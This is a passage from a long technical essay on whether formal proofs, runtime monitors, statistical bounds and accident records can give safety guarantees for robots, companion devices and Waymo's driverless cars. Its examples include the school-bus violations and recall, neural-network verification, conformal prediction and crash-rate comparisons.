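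A regulator could choose something measurable as a stand-in for the norm itself. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate people, including a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, as 星岛's *人工智能︱用户图自残须真人接管对话 网信办规范拟人化互动服务* (2025) reports. Software can easily check that the reminder appears, but someone who pauses briefly every hour and 50 minutes could use the service all day and never see it. The draft also expected providers to assess each user's level of dependence, according to Geo News' *China drafts strict regulations for AI services that engage users emotionally* (2025). Dependence is closer to what matters, but to assess it the provider would have to collect a lot of personal information.

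The standard could instead ban specific tactics. For instance, it could forbid a robot to ask a user to stay after she has said goodbye, or to tell her it will be lonely without her. A monitor would catch the obvious phrases, though not every way of making someone feel guilty.

Inspectors could also look at how the manufacturer trained the robot. Eastern Eye reports that separate guidelines from China's science ministry discourage developers from designing robots to maximise the time people spend with them. If a developer rewarded the robot for each extra minute of conversation, an inspector could find that in the training code without measuring anybody's feelings. Inspecting the training seems the most promising approach to dependence, although a robot could still learn to hold people's attention from a reward for something else, such as high ratings.

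A total ban on emotional companionship would be easy to check but would go further than the ministry wants. According to Таралеж's *Китай предлага правила, които да предотвратят влюбването на хората в хуманоидни роботи*, the ministry recognises that robots can be good company for older people and wants basic companionship functions to be available at no extra charge.

### Are social failures serious enough to need proof?

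Many social failures do little harm. If the airport robot interrupts a traveller, she loses a few seconds and can walk away, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues accept that a small intrusion on someone's personal space may not matter. Norms also vary between places, so an engineer might spend months proving that a robot follows a rule that is wrong for the next building. Fixing these failures as people complain about them would usually take less work.

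That argument is weaker when the person can't walk away. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, reported that a Starship delivery robot had blocked a dropped kerb in Pittsburgh while she was crossing the road. She was still in the road when the traffic lights changed. The University of Pittsburgh paused its trial of the robots.

The parcel robot's stopping rule could make such an incident worse. The robot has to stand still once a wheelchair user comes within a metre, so if it is on a dropped kerb, it keeps blocking her way while she waits in the road. Standing still is therefore not a safe fallback state there.

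A better specification would let the robot onto the ramp only when the way ahead is clear, and require it to leave within a few seconds. If somebody still blocks its way, an exception could let it back away from the wheelchair user at 0.3 metres per second. At that speed, the 40-kilogram robot has 1.8 joules of kinetic energy. An engineer could prove that the robot follows these rules because they concern positions and speeds. But the proof would assume that the robot's map shows every dropped kerb and that nobody is standing behind the robot.

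Public records of comparable failures by care robots seem to be scarce, so the case for formal guarantees on robots that care for people with dementia rests mainly on worked examples such as the fall rule. In that example, a robot following a rule to ask permission leaves an injured person on the floor. A proof that the robot always calls for help when the person doesn't respond would be valuable.

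China has partly avoided the problem of measuring harm to children by using age limits. Таралеж reports that since July 2026, under-18s in China may not use virtual partners, and under-14s need a parent's consent to use AI that converses like a person. An app can ask for proof of age at registration, but a robot shared by a family has to work out which member of the family is talking to it.

It seems reasonable to prove that a robot follows the few social norms that, if broken, could trap someone or leave them without help. Designers can test the other norms and change them when people object.

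### When people get used to the robot

Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that, besides becoming less cautious, people may show less emotion once a robot is no longer new and give it fewer instructions as they come to trust it. A care robot that learned in its first week what distress looks like on a user's face might later miss her distress because she no longer shows it as visibly. It could then keep the curtains closed when the distress rule requires it to open them. If she stops correcting the robot, she may be content with it or may have given up.

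Familiarity threatens the parcel robot's deliveries more than its safety, because people can't run any faster once they are used to robots. But once pedestrians learn that the robot always stops for them, they may no longer make room for it, which would undermine the proof that it will deliver its parcels, and children may stand in front of it for fun. Engineers should therefore base safety proofs on physical limits where they can, and rely on people's habits only where a wrong assumption would only cause a delay.

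Social norms are hard to write as rules because they are largely habits, and the robot itself changes them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that differences in driving culture around the world may come from drivers repeatedly adapting to each other, and the same could happen on pavements. People in one city might learn to step around delivery robots, while people in another learn to walk straight at them.

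A monitor can detect that a model has gone out of date. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of pedestrians will come within a metre of the robot. If 35 of the next 200 do so, the chance of seeing at least that many under the old model is less than one in a thousand, so the engineer should replace the model and redo any proof that relied on it. According to Calinescu and colleagues, how a robot can adapt to its users during operation and keep its guarantees is an open problem. One partial answer would be to prove in advance that the robot follows the rules with several kinds of user, and let it switch only between the models of those users.

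Emotional dependence is also a kind of adaptation. It may take months to develop, so a test during the robot's first week in a home wouldn't detect it.

### What would settle whether formal norms help

The studies so far mostly concern the people who write the rules. The nine students in the RoVer study were designers, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes a tool for checking SLEEC rules, includes a preliminary study with eight people who might write them. Results are also hard to compare because, as Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt point out in *Guidelines for a Human-Robot Interaction Specification Language*, researchers have few common standards for testing such tools.

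A better test would be to put an information robot in a busy building and turn its checked rules on for some randomly chosen days and off for the others, without telling visitors which. If the robot interrupted people in 20% of conversations without the rules and in 10% with them, researchers would need about 200 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also record whether visitors got the information they came for, since a robot can avoid interrupting anyone by hardly speaking.

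People who haven't seen the formulas should count the interruptions. The robot's own monitor would miss interruptions during long pauses or sign language, because its definition of speaking leaves these out, and the robot would appear to improve even if visitors noticed no change. The researchers could also include a robot whose designers had spent as much time on ordinary user testing. Without that comparison, the trial would show that effort improves a robot, but not whether formal rules are a good use of that effort.

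A trial on emotional dependence would have to last for months. Researchers could randomly give some users a robot with break reminders and a ban on guilt-inducing phrases, and others the same robot without them. They could measure how much time each group spends with other people and how users cope when the robot is away for repair. China's drafters have 18 months, which is long enough for a small trial, and the manufacturers working with them could supply the robots.

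## Whether a proof survives learned perception and learned control

The parcel robot must stand still whenever a person is near. A neural network estimates from camera images whether somebody is there, because no sensor measures this directly. The network learned from labelled pictures, so nobody wrote down how it tells a person from a post.

Proofs about robots usually leave out perception. Manganaris and colleagues describe the standard model, which includes a labelling function that maps each state of the world to the statements that are true in it. A model checker takes those labels as given, but a robot on a pavement has to work them out from its sensors and sometimes gets them wrong.

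So an engineer who wants to guarantee

G (person near ⇒ stopped)

can prove only this about the robot's software:

G (person detected ⇒ stopped)

She has to assume G (person near ⇒ person detected) to get from what she can prove to what she wants. Missed detections threaten this guarantee, but false alarms don't, because they only make the robot stop too often.

### A rule that is easy to write

Waymo's driverless cars have repeatedly broken a traffic rule that takes one line of temporal logic. In Texas, a driver who approaches a school bus that has stopped for children with its signals on must stop before reaching it. According to the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, she may not proceed until the bus moves off, its driver signals her to go, or the signals go off. Slightly simplified, that is

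G ((bus stopped ∧ signals active) ⇒ (¬passing W (bus moving ∨ waved on ∨ signals off)))

W stands for "weak until", which works like "until" (U) except that the awaited event may never happen. With U, if a bus broke down with its lights flashing, every waiting car would violate the rule.

The difficult part of the formula is "signals active", but some simpler physics also has to be settled. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 38 metres to stop. Its software has to recognise the signals from at least that far away, and the rule needs an exception for signals that come on when the car is already closer.

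### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The weather was clear and the road dry. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence from video. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed before the assistant replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it, and nobody was hurt.

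The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause. But the car had stopped before any of the human drivers did, so its own perception probably wasn't the main problem. The failed assumption was that the assistant's answer was true. Once the software records "signals active" as false, the formula permits the car to go. Even if an engineer had proved that the software obeys the formula, the car would still have passed the bus.

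The wording of the question can't have helped, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have shown which.

A runtime monitor could have compared the answer with the car's own camera images. If the software still assigned a substantial probability to flashing lights or an extended stop arm, the monitor could have kept the car stopped and asked a second assistant. Stopping is a good fallback here because it delays the car by a minute at most. If the software and the assistant each miss active signals once in a hundred times, and their errors are independent, the car will pass illegally once in 10,000 times when both must report that the signals are off, compared with about once in 50 when either report is enough. But the assistant presumably looks at pictures from the same cameras, so low sun could mislead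 both. The monitor also would not have caught the error if the car's software had recorded the signals as off.

The other traffic would have been a poor guide, because five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo told CBS News that human drivers in Austin commit more than 10,000 violations a year (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

### A recall for a different fault

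The January case came after Waymo had recalled its software to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

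The fault it reported had nothing to do with recognising lights. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which include school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the road. In effect the software contained two rules:

- G (signals active ⇒ ¬passing)
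- G (impeding a priority vehicle ⇒ moving on)

When both conditions hold and the only way forward is past the bus, no controller can obey both rules. The checks that found conflicts between care-robot rules could have found this one from the written rules alone.

Waymo's recall is some of the best evidence for formal verification in self-driving cars, because the car could go when it should have stayed put for a bus, even with the bus's signals perfectly visible. The feature responsible had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, which began only with a release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. Before that release, a proof that covered every possible prediction would have exposed the conflict between staying put for the bus and getting out of its way, whereas road testing might not have. Waymo's remedy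 was to give staying put the higher priority.

Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions. By late January, Austin had recorded at least four more violations. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes about the safety of self-driving cars, asks what criteria a company should use to suspend operations once it has proof that its cars are breaking road rules. Such criteria would be a kind of monitor for a whole fleet, and companies could publish the threshold in advance.

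On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy works. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the remedy was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026".

That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. A citation requires somebody to record the violation and somebody to issue a penalty, and the period includes the summer holidays. The statement would be much more informative if it included the number of buses with active signals that the cars met in that time.

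### Proving things about the network itself

A trained neural network is a long piece of arithmetic, so engineers can in principle prove things about it directly. In the most common type, each unit adds up weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once engineers know which units output zero, they can work out the rest with simple algebra.

Suppose a tiny network slows a robot down when the robot drifts off its path by x metres, where x is between −0.1 and 0.1. One unit outputs max(0, x), another outputs max(0, −x), and the network adds them. The engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 0.15. If she bounds each unit separately, each can reach 0.1, so her bound on the sum is 0.2 and the proof fails. But the robot can't drift left and right at once. If she treats the two directions as separate cases, the sum is at most 0.1 in each, and the proof succeeds.

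The method also scales badly because it splits the problem into cases. Each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. The networks that researchers proposed for the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu each have 300 such units, so there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verifiers can handle networks of this size because they rule out nearly all of the cases early. But these networks take only five inputs, whereas one high-definition colour image contains about 6.2 million numbers, and the networks that interpret such images may have millions of units.

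The larger problem is deciding what to prove, and a faster computer wouldn't solve it. Nobody can define "a school bus with active signals" as a condition on pixels, which is largely why engineers use a network to recognize one. Researchers usually prove that small changes to a particular picture, such as slightly different brightness, don't change the network's classification. Such a proof gives little assurance about a bus whose lights look unlike any in the pictures used. Verification suits small control networks much better, because their inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, and an engineer can write down what the network should do with them.

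### A statistical bound on missed signals

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee, but it works for a network of any size. It uses recorded examples to decide how cautious the software has to be. For the bus rule, it might go like this:

1. Record 999 encounters with buses whose signals are on, and confirm this from the buses' own cameras.
2. For each encounter, note the lowest probability that the network gave to "signals active" at any moment.
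3. Sort these 999 scores and find the tenth lowest, which might be 0.22.
4. Keep the car stopped whenever the network's probability is 0.22 or higher.

If the next bus comes from the same mix of buses and conditions as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the tenth-lowest score is at most 10 in 1,000. The car therefore misses active signals in at most 1% of encounters, but it waits even when the network estimates a 78% chance that they are off. The theorem does not limit how often the car waits when the signals are off.

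Step 2 uses the lowest score in a whole encounter because the car can drive off at any moment. Separate 1% bounds for each camera frame would soon add up to more than 100%, as they did for the humanoid filter SHIELD.

Waymo told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If 2,000 of them involve active signals, a 1% bound on missed signals allows 20 misses a week. A bound of one in 10,000 would need at least 9,999 recorded encounters. With exactly 9,999, the threshold would be the lowest recorded score, so one unusual recording could make the car wait at every bus it met.

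The 1% is also an average. If 2% of buses have unusual lights and the network misses half of those buses, these misses can use up the entire allowance, and the children on those buses get very little protection. Two days after the January case, a Waymo car passed another Austin bus, built by a different manufacturer and running a special-needs route. It isn't known whether that bus's lights mattered. Engineers could collect separate recordings for each type of bus, and 99 recordings are enough for a 1% bound on one type. Waymo and the school district have at least discussed the right data. They met in December to review data on light patterns and conditions, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026).

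A bound on the network wouldn't have covered the remote assistant in Michigan. To cover remote assistants, Waymo would have to score the final decision to go, with their answers included.

### Learned controllers with a certificate

Engineers can let a network learn how to move a robot and still check the result without having to trust the training. They train the network to produce a certificate along with the controller. One kind of certificate is a barrier function h, like the one in the F-16's filter. A separate program, which does have to be trusted, then checks that h is positive where the robot starts, that h is negative wherever the robot would be in danger, and that the controller never lets h fall below zero.

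For a wheeled robot at distance x from a kerb, moving at speed v with brakes that manage b, a network might arrive at

h = x − v²/2b

which is the distance to spare after braking. Suppose that v is 1.5 metres per second and b is 1.5 metres per second squared. At 0.75 metres from the kerb, h is zero and the robot must brake fully. If the learned controller brakes at only 1.35 there, h falls by 0.15 metres per second, and the checker reports this state as a counterexample. The engineer adds it to the training data and tries again until the checker finds none.

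For a robot described by two variables, a checker that divides each variable into 100 steps has 10,000 combinations to examine. TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints, has 66 joint angles and speeds, which gives 100⁶⁶ combinations. Better methods than a plain grid exist, but this growth is roughly why certificates work for carts and small drones and not yet for whole humanoids.

The certificate also assumes that x is known. If a camera estimates the distance, and a conformal bound puts its error at at most 0.4 metres in 95% of approaches, the robot can subtract 0.4 from h and brake earlier. The combined guarantee then holds in 95% of approaches, however rigorous the checker was.

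### Filters that needn't recognise anything

A simple verified filter avoids some of these difficulties because a robot can stop for an object without identifying it. A laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest solid object is enough for the braking rules described earlier. But the filter should have its own sensor, because if it shares a camera network with the main controller, both will miss any child the network fails to detect.

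Waymo similarly notes in its recall report that the systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while its cars passed the buses. This probably reduced the danger. But Texas drivers have to stop because a child may step out from in front of the bus too late for anyone to brake, and a distance sensor can't detect her until she does. In one violation that Austin recorded, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

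A laser scanner can't tell whether a red light is flashing either. A filter for the bus rule would have to be cruder. It might stop the car for every large stationary vehicle with a stop arm or lights it can't classify. That would be easier to get right than recognising active signals, but the extra stops would annoy drivers behind the car.

### Robots that follow instructions in words

Some newer robots take instructions in ordinary language. In a vision-language-action model, a single network receives camera images and a sentence such as "put the jar on the shelf" and outputs the arm's movements. Other designs use a language model to plan a series of named steps, which conventional software carries out.

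One way to get guarantees back is to translate the instruction into temporal logic and verify a plan against the formula. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, point out that many translation programs produce formulas that are logically tidy and useless. For "find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping", such a program gives

F (p₁ ∧ F p₂)

The order is right, but nothing connects p₁ or p₂ to anything the robot can do. GinSign matches each phrase to the robot's list of actions and objects. It chooses the action first and then considers only objects of a suitable type. With ten actions that each take two objects from a list of 100, it makes one choice among ten and two choices among 100, instead of one choice among 100,000.

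In tests, 95.5% of GinSign's formulas were logically equivalent to the correct ones, about 1.4 times the score of the best earlier method. At that rate, a household robot that took 20 instructions a day would misunderstand nearly one a day on average and carry out a proven plan for the wrong task. If the robot read the formula back in plain English, the user could catch some of these mistakes. The permanent safety rules should be in a separate specification that no instruction can change. GinSign also links words only to terms in the robot's vocabulary, so the robot still depends on its camera to tell whether the object on the table is the bookbag.

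Filters on a robot's actions work best when the actions have names. If the rule is that a jar must be closed before the robot lifts it,

¬lifted W closed

a filter can refuse the step "lift jar" until "close jar" has succeeded. A vision-language-action model outputs only joint movements, so the filter has to recognise that a particular movement is about to lift an open jar. It also needs somewhere safe to go, because an arm that freezes while tilting a full jar will spill it. Limits on speed and contact energy carry over more easily, since a filter such as SARA shield checks the movement and doesn't depend on what it is for.

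In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how these models behave without a filter. They built 200 simulated household tasks, including closing jars, retrieving crockery from clutter and moving stacked dishes, and wrote safety rules for each in temporal logic. Monitors checked the rules at every step of more than 23,000 runs, in which the models received ordinary instructions and nobody tried to cause trouble.

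For the models trained for these tasks, between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke a safety rule. Two of these models had almost the same success rate (32.0% and 31.8%), but one broke the rules six percentage points more often.

Models as released by their developers appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but in at least half of those runs the arm never touched any of the objects. When it did touch something, it broke a rule in 30% to 54% of runs. For one model, π0.5, further training on safe demonstrations cut violations in runs with contact from 54% to 21%. Its overall violation rate fell only from 22% to 17.5%, because the share of runs with contact rose from 41% to 84%. Another model, SmolVLA, also had fewer violations in runs with contact after this training, but its overall rate rose from 17% to 37%.

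After this training, the models completed 7.5% to 29.8% of tasks without breaking a rule. More demonstrations of the same kind didn't close the gap, and similar failures appeared on a physical arm. Including the safety rule in the instruction had mixed effects. A plain English version raised π0.5's score on the jar tasks by 12.5 points but lowered its score on the stacking tasks by about eight. Giving a network a rule as input doesn't guarantee that its actions will comply, even when the rule is a formula.

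These results are a strong reason not to let such models operate among the public without a filter. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a 2026 survey by Kim, Park and colleagues, also finds weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of contact, and limited evidence for methods that try to make the model itself choose safe actions.

ManiGuard's monitors read the exact position of every object from the simulator, which showed whether the jar was closed. No household robot will have that data. On a real robot, a lid that looks closed but isn't could lead the model to cause a violation and the same monitor to miss it.

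### Connecting the proof to the street

Guarantees about a robot's own body come closest to holding in the physical world. A limit on wheel or joint speed depends on a sensor that measures one quantity directly, and engineers can test that sensor or add a second one. Even so, Amazon's drones cut their motors in mid-air because their software wrongly detected the ground. Guarantees about the distance to solid objects are nearly as good if the robot has suitable sensors and the weather doesn't interfere with them. But when a rule involves a bus, a signal, a closed jar or a person's consent, the proof covers only what the software has recorded, and somebody has to measure how often that record is wrong.

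That measurement is feasible for school buses. A bus could log exactly when its signals were on, and Waymo could match those logs with what its cars recorded, though an independent body should do the matching because Waymo has an interest in the result. About 30,000 encounters in a row without a missed signal would give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 10,000. At 2,000 encounters a week, that would take 15 school weeks. After a software update, engineers could run the stored images through the new version instead of starting again, but this wouldn't show whether the car now stops somewhere with a worse view.

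It might be better still if school buses transmitted the state of their signals by radio, so the car wouldn't have to interpret red lights. If the car received no message, it would have to assume the signals were active, since the transmitter might be broken. School districts would also have to cooperate.

The maker of a care robot can't wait for 30,000 falls, but it can give the robot a second source for the few most important facts. For example, a pressure mat or a wearable alarm can also detect when the user is on the floor.

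## Whether accident records can replace proof

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. No theorem covers a whole car on a public street, but a fleet of this size has driven far enough for a comparison with human drivers. Waymo publishes one itself:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
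|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These are Waymo's own figures, although other researchers can check the crash counts against the reports the company has to file with NHTSA. Its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where average drivers would have had about 58, and about 183 crashes with any injury instead of 1,024. Luck could account for some of the difference, since three is a small number, but the 95% confidence interval for a count of three only goes up to 8.8, which is still 85% below the benchmark. A pedestrian who only wants to avoid being hit might reasonably trust this record more than a theorem about following distances.

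### How Waymo builds the comparison

The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and official estimates of how far people drive. Waymo's researchers use data from the areas where its taxis operate, and count only passenger vehicles on similar types of road, which excludes motorways. They also give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. The benchmark varies widely by location. For injury crashes, it is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

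NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo raises the any-injury benchmark to allow for them. Without this correction the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the other two benchmarks, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

The rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, they have one crash in 200 miles. A taxi that travels 100 miles and then collides with a car outside its fleet has one crash in 100 miles. Counting crashes would make the taxi look twice as dangerous, even though it and the first two cars each had one collision in 100 miles.

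*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied this method to Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles, up to January 2025. The study is Waymo's own and relies on the company's mileage data, but it passed peer review. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the human benchmark, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

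*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. The reduction has therefore stayed about the same while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares driverless cars with human drivers by the share of crashes of each type, which doesn't require mileage. If junction crashes fall by more than crashes in general, their share has to shrink. In Waymo's figures, it shrinks from about 39% of injury crashes to 8%. This method and the mileage-based one give results in the same direction, which is reassuring because this one doesn't depend on the company's mileage. But crash shares alone can't show whether crashes overall have become rarer.

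### What the comparison leaves out

The benchmark covers everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or reading a message. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody can calculate their crash rate because nobody records how many miles they drive. To match Waymo's rate of injury crashes, these drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver, and to match its rate of serious ones, about 19 times as safe. Some drivers may be that safe, but attentive drivers as a group seem unlikely to be.

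Waymo's cars are newer than most, but that explains very little of their lower rate of injury claims. The insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, studied 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars in general. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reduction was still 90%.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used a different benchmark, human drivers for Uber and other ride-hailing services in San Francisco. This is arguably fairer, since those drivers do the same job as Waymo's driverless cars. But Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles in that pilot. Average drivers in San Francisco would have had about 0.4 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so the comparison provided little evidence about serious injuries.

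In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding, who don't work for Waymo, matched crashes of automated vehicles from several companies with similar crashes of human drivers. They found that automated vehicles did better in most conditions but worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. Because they compared crashes rather than crash rates per mile, part of the difference could come from when and where the vehicles drove. A company could check this by publishing its crash rates by time of day. Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the official figures for how far people drive are annual averages.

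Waymo's figures also omit some crashes. If its researchers can't get the police report in time, they class a crash as "unknown" in the serious-injury category, so the count of three could rise. They leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because such a car wouldn't appear as a crashed vehicle in police data either. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it excludes the case that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas raised against RSS, in which a car brakes repeatedly until two drivers behind it collide. A crash rate also excludes dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone, such as passing a stopped school bus.

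The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 with injuries, compared with an expected 169, and those 88 make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault. But in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, the car ran into the vehicle ahead only once, in a simulation. So in most of the 88 crashes, another driver probably hit the taxi. A proof that the taxi keeps a safe following distance wouldn't have prevented those.

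### How many miles are enough

If a robot has a probability p of a dangerous failure on each mile, the chance that it completes n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a robot has a small probability p of failing on each mile, its chance of completing n miles without a failure drops to 5% when pn is about 3. A robot that has completed n miles without a failure therefore has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

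Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

Waymo's published record doesn't meet this condition. At the end of June 2026 the fleet was 3.7 million miles short, less than two weeks of driving at its recent average pace. The absence of deaths is harder to establish, because Waymo's published rates combine fatal crashes with those that cause serious injuries. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to nearly 580 million. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths.

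Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the count. At the death rate of human drivers, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Waymo averaged about 12.6 million miles a month between January 2025 and June 2026. At that pace it would need more than 50 years to drive that far, and a better estimate wouldn't justify 96 deaths.

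Researchers therefore use injuries as a guide to deaths, because injuries are more common and can be measured over fewer miles. This assumes that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths. Waymo's figures are encouraging because its cars reduced serious injuries more than minor ones. But a rare fault, such as failing to detect a person lying in the road, could kill someone while barely changing the number of injuries.

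Hours are a more natural measure for most other robots. Showing that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes three million hours of operation without such a failure. A large company could log those hours in 300 days by running a thousand delivery robots ten hours a day, but a single robot on the same schedule would need more than 800 years.

Aviation authorities' target for failures that would bring down an airliner is about one per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, showing that machines meet this target would require running 10,000 of them continuously for 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, who worked at NASA, made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the shortcut of running two programs side by side and multiplying their failure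 probabilities. As with the camera and the laser scanner, multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent, and testing for independence would take as long as testing the combined system.

This argument is much weaker for cars. At an average of 30 miles per hour, American drivers cause one death in about three million hours, so aviation's target is more than 300 times as strict. A large fleet can collect enough data to compare its safety record with that of human drivers, but not enough to show that it is as reliable as a flight-control system.

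### When the record stops applying

Waymo's record combines many versions of its software. The company argues that safety researchers routinely combine versions of a technology and, correctly, that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. At 12.6 million miles a month, a month without a serious-injury crash would show only that a new release's rate of such crashes was below 0.24 per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, so this wouldn't show that the release was safer than average drivers.

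The injury figures have been stable, which suggests that most updates haven't made the cars much worse. But the school-bus fault began with one release, and nobody could have predicted it from the record of earlier releases, however long. Waymo itself assesses each release before deployment rather than relying on crash rates, and uses the crash data afterwards to check that its assessments work.

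The record applies to new cities only if their streets and weather are similar. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the Atlanta figure rests on much less evidence. At the rate for human drivers, Waymo's cars would have had about ten such crashes in Los Angeles and two in Atlanta. Average drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the Atlanta mileage without any. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the record can't show how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

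New kinds of robot have the weakest records. A fleet of 200 humanoids, each working 2,000 hours a year, would accumulate 400,000 hours in its first year. If none of them injured anyone, the manufacturer could claim with 95% confidence that the injury rate was below one per 133,000 hours, provided that the design didn't change during the year. New designs usually do change in that time, because engineers improve them quickly.

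The figure also has no human baseline. Police forces have collected crash reports for decades, but nobody counts the injuries per hour caused by people carrying boxes through shopping centres. The NHTSA order that requires Waymo to report its crashes also doesn't apply to a humanoid indoors. Manufacturers and regulators could start collecting such data now, including falls and near misses, to have a record by the time these robots are common.

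### How a proof can shorten the testing

Engineers can use conservative Bayesian inference to combine a proof with test hours. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied this method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Before the tests, a robot's assessor states only what she can justify, such as being 90% confident that a certain failure can't happen. For the other 10%, she assumes the worst case, in which the failure rate is just above the permitted limit and therefore hard to detect.

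If θ is her initial confidence and p the limit, then after T hours without a failure her confidence that the robot is within the limit is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)·e^(−pT))

For a limit of one failure per million hours, she would need these test hours to reach 95%:

| Initial confidence that the failure can't happen | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
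| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | None |

A strong proof could therefore remove three quarters of the testing, while one that leaves the assessor at 50% removes almost none. The last row requires no testing, so the result depends heavily on a number that somebody has to judge.

The rule that a humanoid's software must never cut the motors while the robot is standing is a good candidate for this method. Once an engineer has proved that the software follows the rule, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the sensors report the posture correctly. Faulty sensor readings caused Amazon's drones to fall out of the air, so an assessor might start with well below 90% confidence that the rule will hold in operation. The method is much less useful for the claim that a car will never be in a fatal crash, because no proof could justify high confidence in that.

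Engineers can also use a proof to decide which situations to test. The parcel robot's theorem implies that it can hit someone while moving only if an assumption fails, such as when a person approaches faster than V. If the fleet records 20 such approaches in 100,000 hours, the true rate is probably below one in 3,400 hours. Engineers could then stage 3,000 fast approaches with a dummy. If the robot never hits it, the chance of a collision per approach is below about one in 1,000. Together these bounds give less than one such collision in 3.4 million hours, with at least 90% confidence. Showing this from the accident record alone, even at that lower confidence, would take nearly eight million hours. The method works only if the other assumptions hold and the dummy moves like a real person, and a toddler's movements may be hard to imitate.

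Proofs are also useful when software changes often. If a verified filter can override the main controller, engineers can replace the controller every month without changing the filter. The proof still applies, and so does most of the evidence about the filter's sensors and brakes.

### What the new UN regulation asks for

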